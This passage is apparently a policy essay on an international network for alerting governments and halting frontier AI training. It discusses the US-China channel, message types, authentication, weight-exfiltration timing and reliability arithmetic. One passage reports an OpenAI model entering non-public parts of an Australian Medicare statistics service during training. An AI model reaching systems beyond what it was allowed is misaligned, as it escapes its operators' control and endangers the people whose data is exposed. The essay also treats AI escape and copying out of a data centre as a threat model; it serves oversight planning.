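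On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the US-China AI channel as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the public still did not know who would staff it, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that, after the two presidents met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That agreement does not settle who would staff the channel.

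| Arrangement | Must somebody answer at night? | Could that office order a halt? |
|---|---|---|
| Network of AI institutes | No | No |
| EU AI Office | No | The Commission can take a model off the EU market but cannot stop training elsewhere |
| California and New York reporting laws | No | No |
| China's emergency plan | Probably, for domestic calls | Chinese authorities probably could, within China |
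| US–China channel | Not announced | Not announced |

Few governments are well prepared at home. The World Internet Conference report assessed 24 countries from public information up to August 2026. Fourteen had relatively stable arrangements for taking part in international AI bodies, but only seven had them for notifying other countries of risks and holding joint exercises, six for reporting incidents and near misses, and five for controlling how companies deploy models. Thirteen of the 24 are high-income countries, so the worldwide shares are presumably lower. The report suggests "cross-border specialist contact points" with escalation criteria and response deadlines, but only as one item in a long table of ideas.

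### Proposals for stopping chips and proposals for making calls

Proposals for halting AI development have mostly focused on chips. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) call for an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt frontier AI on demand. They want governments to build it before agreeing to use it. The halt would last until the field had justified confidence that work could resume without catastrophic risk, which they think could take decades. Their list of about 400 research questions includes what a suitable emergency response plan would be for AI projects and for governments.

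*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Pause Button" that combines limits built into chips, tracking of chips from factory to user, and restrictions on exports and production. Some of the hardware could shut down large clusters remotely or automatically. The framework has stages for setting rules, enforcing them and checking compliance, but none for one government to alert another that an immediate halt is needed.

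The most detailed treatment of urgent messages concerns communication inside a single government. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines the United States running one national project to build AI that matches human abilities. Its technical staff would need a fast way to tell the top of government about a dangerous discovery. The model is CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence created in 1959. Any official could write a CRITIC message, but only the National Security Agency could transmit it, and the system delivered it to all recipients at once, ahead of other traffic. According to a declassified CIA report, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. The agencies were assessing their own performance, but the design suits a contact network because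 a junior person can raise the alarm without approval while a single office controls what goes out.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) draws directly on the nuclear and health networks. The health regulations oblige states to pass on signals within a time limit, and the IAEA provides a shared vocabulary for incidents. Mengesha warns that without preparation, officials in an AI crisis will hold critical conversations for the first time or without knowing how the others reason. He proposes a registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file plans in advance, of the form "if this happens, we will do that". The paper makes the older networks look stronger than they are, since governments can put off their notification deadlines, but filing decisions in advance would shorten the wait for approval that slowed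 many health focal points.

Other proposals concern communication between Washington and Beijing. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, recommends a standing dialogue modelled on the two countries' military maritime talks, because such talks last when meetings are regular and the scope stays narrow. A proposal on Lawfare, a national security law website, calls for an "AI hotline" or an explicit agreement to use existing hotlines for AI incidents. These ideas would help one government explain an accident to the other, but in a halt the person who takes the call must also be able to get systems switched off.

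### Which states have to be in it

A halt depends on the states with the largest data centres, above all the United States and China, and on those that could quickly take over work stopped elsewhere. There might be about ten such states, and a small group is easier to reach, train and hold to a deadline.

The case for including countries without frontier developers is that the harm can occur anywhere. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said one of its models entered non-public parts of a statistics service run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients. Australia would have urgent questions about an event like that even without a frontier developer of its own.

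The network could therefore have an inner and an outer group. States in the inner group would have to confirm that they had stopped the specified work. All other states would receive warnings and could send warnings and questions. The nuclear network is similarly lopsided, since few of its members run power reactors. A state should join the inner group when it builds a large enough data centre. Otherwise a halt would encourage building data centres in outer-group states.

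The network would also need someone to run its central duty room. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to the World Internet Conference report. But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that at the Shenzhen summit in November, President Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI. Washington is therefore unlikely to send its alarms through a body founded in Shanghai. A small office that only checks, time-stamps and copies messages may be the most that Washington and Beijing would both accept. It could start with those two governments and a few neutral staff.

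### The messages

| Message | What it means | Who may send it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Something dangerous has happened or may happen; it commits the recipient to nothing | Any duty officer |
| Request to halt | Asks named states to stop specified work for a fixed period | A senior official on call |
| Confirmation | Lists the sites that have stopped, and when | The contact point, after checking with the sites |
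| Dispute | Declines or questions the request, with reasons | A senior official on call |
| All-clear | Specified work may resume | The states that halted, jointly |

A named person, not an automatic reply, should acknowledge each message within minutes. For a halt, though, the useful reply is confirmation that the halt has happened, which should name each site so that other countries can check it.

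The network should also give a government that will not stop a proper way to refuse. China's open refusal of the American call after the balloon incident was more informative than silence would have been. A state that disputes a request to halt could still hold back new training runs for a day while the two sides compare evidence.

The network also needs a sixth kind of message, a question that the recipient must answer, just as governments must answer questions from WHO. AI incidents will often be noticed first in the country they harm, so the right to ask questions is at least as important as the duty to report incidents.

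Practice messages should look nothing like real ones, to avoid a repeat of Slovenia's mix-up over the Krško leak.

### Proving that a message is real

Software can imitate a minister's voice or produce a convincing official letter in seconds, so neither should be enough to stop a data centre. A request to halt could go through these checks:

1. The sender adds a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute. The recipient checks it against a matching public key that the two offices exchanged in person.
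2. The recipient rings the sender back on a number from its own directory.
3. The two officers each read out part of that day's code from paper tables, which they also exchanged in person.
4. The recipient checks the message's serial number and time, so that an attacker cannot resend an old, genuine message.

This takes perhaps ten minutes, while the IAEA allows its centre half an hour to verify a nuclear notification. A halt may be needed because someone, or an AI system, has broken into computers that everybody trusted. An intruder who stole a signing key could produce a valid digital signature, but would not have the sheet of paper in the safe.

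An all-clear should face stricter checks than a request to halt. A forged halt request leaves expensive chips idle for some hours, but a forged all-clear could restart the system that caused the alarm. One verified request might be enough for a short stop, while an all-clear should come from at least two states by separate routes.

An attacker might block messages instead of forging them. Regular traffic is the best protection, as it was for the American and Russian risk reduction centres. An AI network could carry a short daily exchange, such as a count of large training runs in progress, although governments might refuse to share even that.

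### Weeks for one case, minutes for the other

Suppose a company is 20 days into a 60-day training run when another state presents evidence that the finished model would be dangerous. If the governments take two days to check the evidence, wake the right people and decide, the run advances by a little over 3%. The nuclear network's deadlines, which allow six hours from the first alarm to a confirmed message abroad, would be more than adequate, and even the 24 hours in the health regulations would be enough.

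The situation is different if the alarm comes near the end of the run, or if the partly trained model can already do harm. OpenAI's model got into the Australian service during an exercise that was partly training.

A dangerous system that is already running leaves far less time. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection carrying 10 billion bits a second would move it in 800 seconds, about 13 minutes, and could copy it out of the building 27 times in the six hours of the nuclear schedule.

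No chain of duty officers can act that fast. The engineers on site have to cut the system off under standing authority and report it afterwards. The network must then tell other states within an hour or two what got out, where it may have gone and which similar systems to isolate. Its warning will often arrive after the event, whereas the nuclear network is meant to warn states before the radioactive cloud reaches them.

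### Authority before the phone rings

Giving contact points enough authority would take the most work. An AI network should copy the nuclear Competent Authorities, most of which said they needed no clearance to send a notification, rather than the health focal points that wait for other ministries. It should also go further, because its contact points would be requesting action.

Governments could agree in writing on three levels of authority. The duty officer may acknowledge messages, give warnings and ask questions without permission. A senior official, always on call, may order the specified work to stop for up to 72 hours. Only ministers or the head of government may extend the stop. The 72 hours would give leaders time to talk. According to Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, the telephone link between the American and Chinese defence ministries requires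 48 hours' notice for a call. A 24-hour stop could therefore run out before anyone had spoken.

Hastings-Woodhouse's national project would let both technical staff and leaders start an emergency pause, and would set the threshold for reporting a capability well below the threshold for stopping work. Both ideas also apply to a contact network for an AI halt. If the same finding triggered both the report and the stop, engineers would have a strong reason to hesitate before reporting it.

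The senior official also needs a law to rely on. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks that the US Defense Production Act might allow a de facto ban on frontier training outside a government project, but notes that this use is contested. A company's lawyers would also contest it during an emergency. A short statute would be a better basis if it named the official and set the maximum length of the stop and the compensation for a false alarm. Mengesha's registry could then hold each company's plan for complying with the statute.

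### Reaching the companies and data centres

Plants that can cause a nuclear emergency have a licence, an operator and a regulator who knows the control room's number. A national AI contact point would have to build its own list of numbers. The list might cover every cluster above a set speed, such as the 10²⁰ operations a second that Al Ramiah and colleagues cite from regulatory proposals. For each cluster, it would give the number of the site's control room, where staff already monitor power and cooling at night, and of a duty officer at the company doing the training. Both numbers would be needed because a cloud provider may not know what its customer is running.

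The first order should only require a company to pause the job, save the model and its logs, and cut outside connections. Police in the Budapest network similarly have a company preserve a suspect's data first and leave disclosure for later. Companies would find such an order much easier to obey than one to let foreign inspectors look at their most valuable secrets. Pausing does limited damage because developers save copies of a model during training and can resume from the latest one.

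Many companies train models abroad. An American company with a cluster in the Gulf would be on two lists, and the two contact points would have to agree beforehand which one gives the order.

Checking that a training run has stopped is harder than ordering it to stop. A large run draws a lot of electricity, so the grid operator could see a sudden drop within minutes. But the owner could move other work onto the same chips, or claim to have done so, and power use might then not show whether the run had stopped. Barnett and Scher include how governments can monitor the computers they know about during a halt among the questions they leave for research. A remote switch in the hardware would remove some of the doubt and make most of the phone calls unnecessary, but anyone who stole control of it could turn off a country's data centres.

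### The chance that ten states all answer

If all *n* contact points must answer in time, and each does so independently with probability *p*, the chance that they all do is *pⁿ*.

| Chance that each answers | 3 states | 10 states | 30 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.0002 | practically zero |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

The first row uses the 42% of nuclear contact points that confirmed a test message in 2024. This figure is only an illustration, since it comes from a drill and covers offices worldwide. Ten governments with large AI industries would presumably do much better. The other two rows are more worrying, since a 90% confirmation rate sounds good for an office but would still leave a ten-state halt likely to fail.

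In theory, a second channel helps a lot. If a fax or satellite phone also gets through 90% of the time, independently of the first channel, both fail only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). The chance of reaching each state rises to 0.99, and the chance of reaching all ten rises from 0.35 to 0.90.

Real channels can fail together, because the same officer may be asleep next to both phones or one power cut may cut off both lines. Suppose each channel fails 10% of the time, and half of those failures have a cause that takes out both. Adding the second channel then raises the chance of reaching each state only to about 0.947, and the chance of reaching all ten to about 0.58. To get most of the benefit, the second line should ring in a different building and wake a different person.

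By contrast, if ten offices tended to succeed or fail together, the chance that all of them answer would be higher than the table shows, and with perfect correlation it would be *p*. Time zones reduce this correlation, because at any hour it is the middle of the night for some of the offices.

Requiring every state to answer also makes the network look less reliable than it needs to. If each of ten states has a 0.90 chance of answering in time, the chance that at least nine do is about 0.74, and the secretariat can keep calling the tenth. When the training run lasts 60 days, a state that answers four hours late does little harm. The network should therefore start the halt with the states that have confirmed and treat the missing state as late.

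But answering is only the first step. If each state must also get a decision and reach its data centres, and each of the three steps independently works 99% of the time, the chance that ten states all succeed is 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74.

### What critics would say

Leaders can phone each other, and for a long halt they would have to. Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and their countries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported. But Logogram notes that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the collision of two military aircraft near Hainan in 2001. Leaders also need someone to tell them what has happened before they call. A network of duty officers could do that and keep a halt in place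 for three days while the leaders arranged to talk.

*Call me maybe*, a review for the charity adviser Founders Pledge, found little empirical evidence on crisis hotlines and high uncertainty about how effective they are. The same doubt applies to a new AI line. A government angry enough to ignore a president's call could also tell its duty officers to ignore the phone.

**Nobody has agreed on a trigger, even for the channel that Washington and Beijing have announced.** EconoTimes reported that Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice, so one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. Still, a warning needs no exact trigger. The health regulations use the four rough questions of Annex 2. For the halt itself, Al Ramiah and colleagues favour a limit on computing power, such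 as 10²⁵ operations in one training run, because it is easy to measure and applies before a model's abilities are known.

A computing limit goes out of date as developers learn to do more with less computing power, so the same proposal has an expert panel revise it regularly. The limit would also miss a dangerous model that somebody trained below it or downloaded. Any trigger that needs judgement leaves that judgement to the state with most to lose, as the nuclear convention does. A network could open before governments agreed on a trigger, but until then it would carry warnings and very few requests to halt.

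A contact network cannot create political will. When Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Barnett and Scher argue, fairly, that people who disagree about whether to halt should still agree that humanity ought to be able to. Political will can also arrive suddenly. After Chernobyl, governments agreed a treaty within months, but the operations manual took years. If an AI accident changed minds overnight, a ready list of phone numbers would save months when time mattered most.

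The existing networks do best with news that would come out anyway. A company or government that had just discovered a dangerous ability in its own model could hide it more easily than Japan could have hidden the Fukushima accident, and would have commercial and military reasons to do so. A network that mostly passed on news that was easy to share might even reassure people who ought to be worried. Mengesha proposes that those who file plans post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act on their own triggers. This might influence a company but seems unlikely to influence a great power.

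**The cost of a false alarm would depend on what stops.** Suppose twenty training runs are in progress, each costing $1 billion over 100 days, or $10 million a day. A mistaken three-day halt would waste about $600 million, spread over the whole industry, and the runs could then resume. Stopping AI services that hospitals, banks and software companies use every day would cost far more and might itself do harm. A first request should therefore cover only training, unless a service is the source of the danger. The stop should also lapse after 72 hours unless ministers renew it.

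A state might also raise a false alarm on purpose to slow a rival. A sensible rule would make the requesting state stop its own comparable work first and prove that it had. But a state that is behind loses less from a general stop than one that is ahead, so it could make that offer more often. The leading state would know this and would be inclined to suspect even an honest request. After two or three false alarms, deliberate or not, a duty officer's superiors might well start asking for the evidence before allowing a halt, which would use up the three days.
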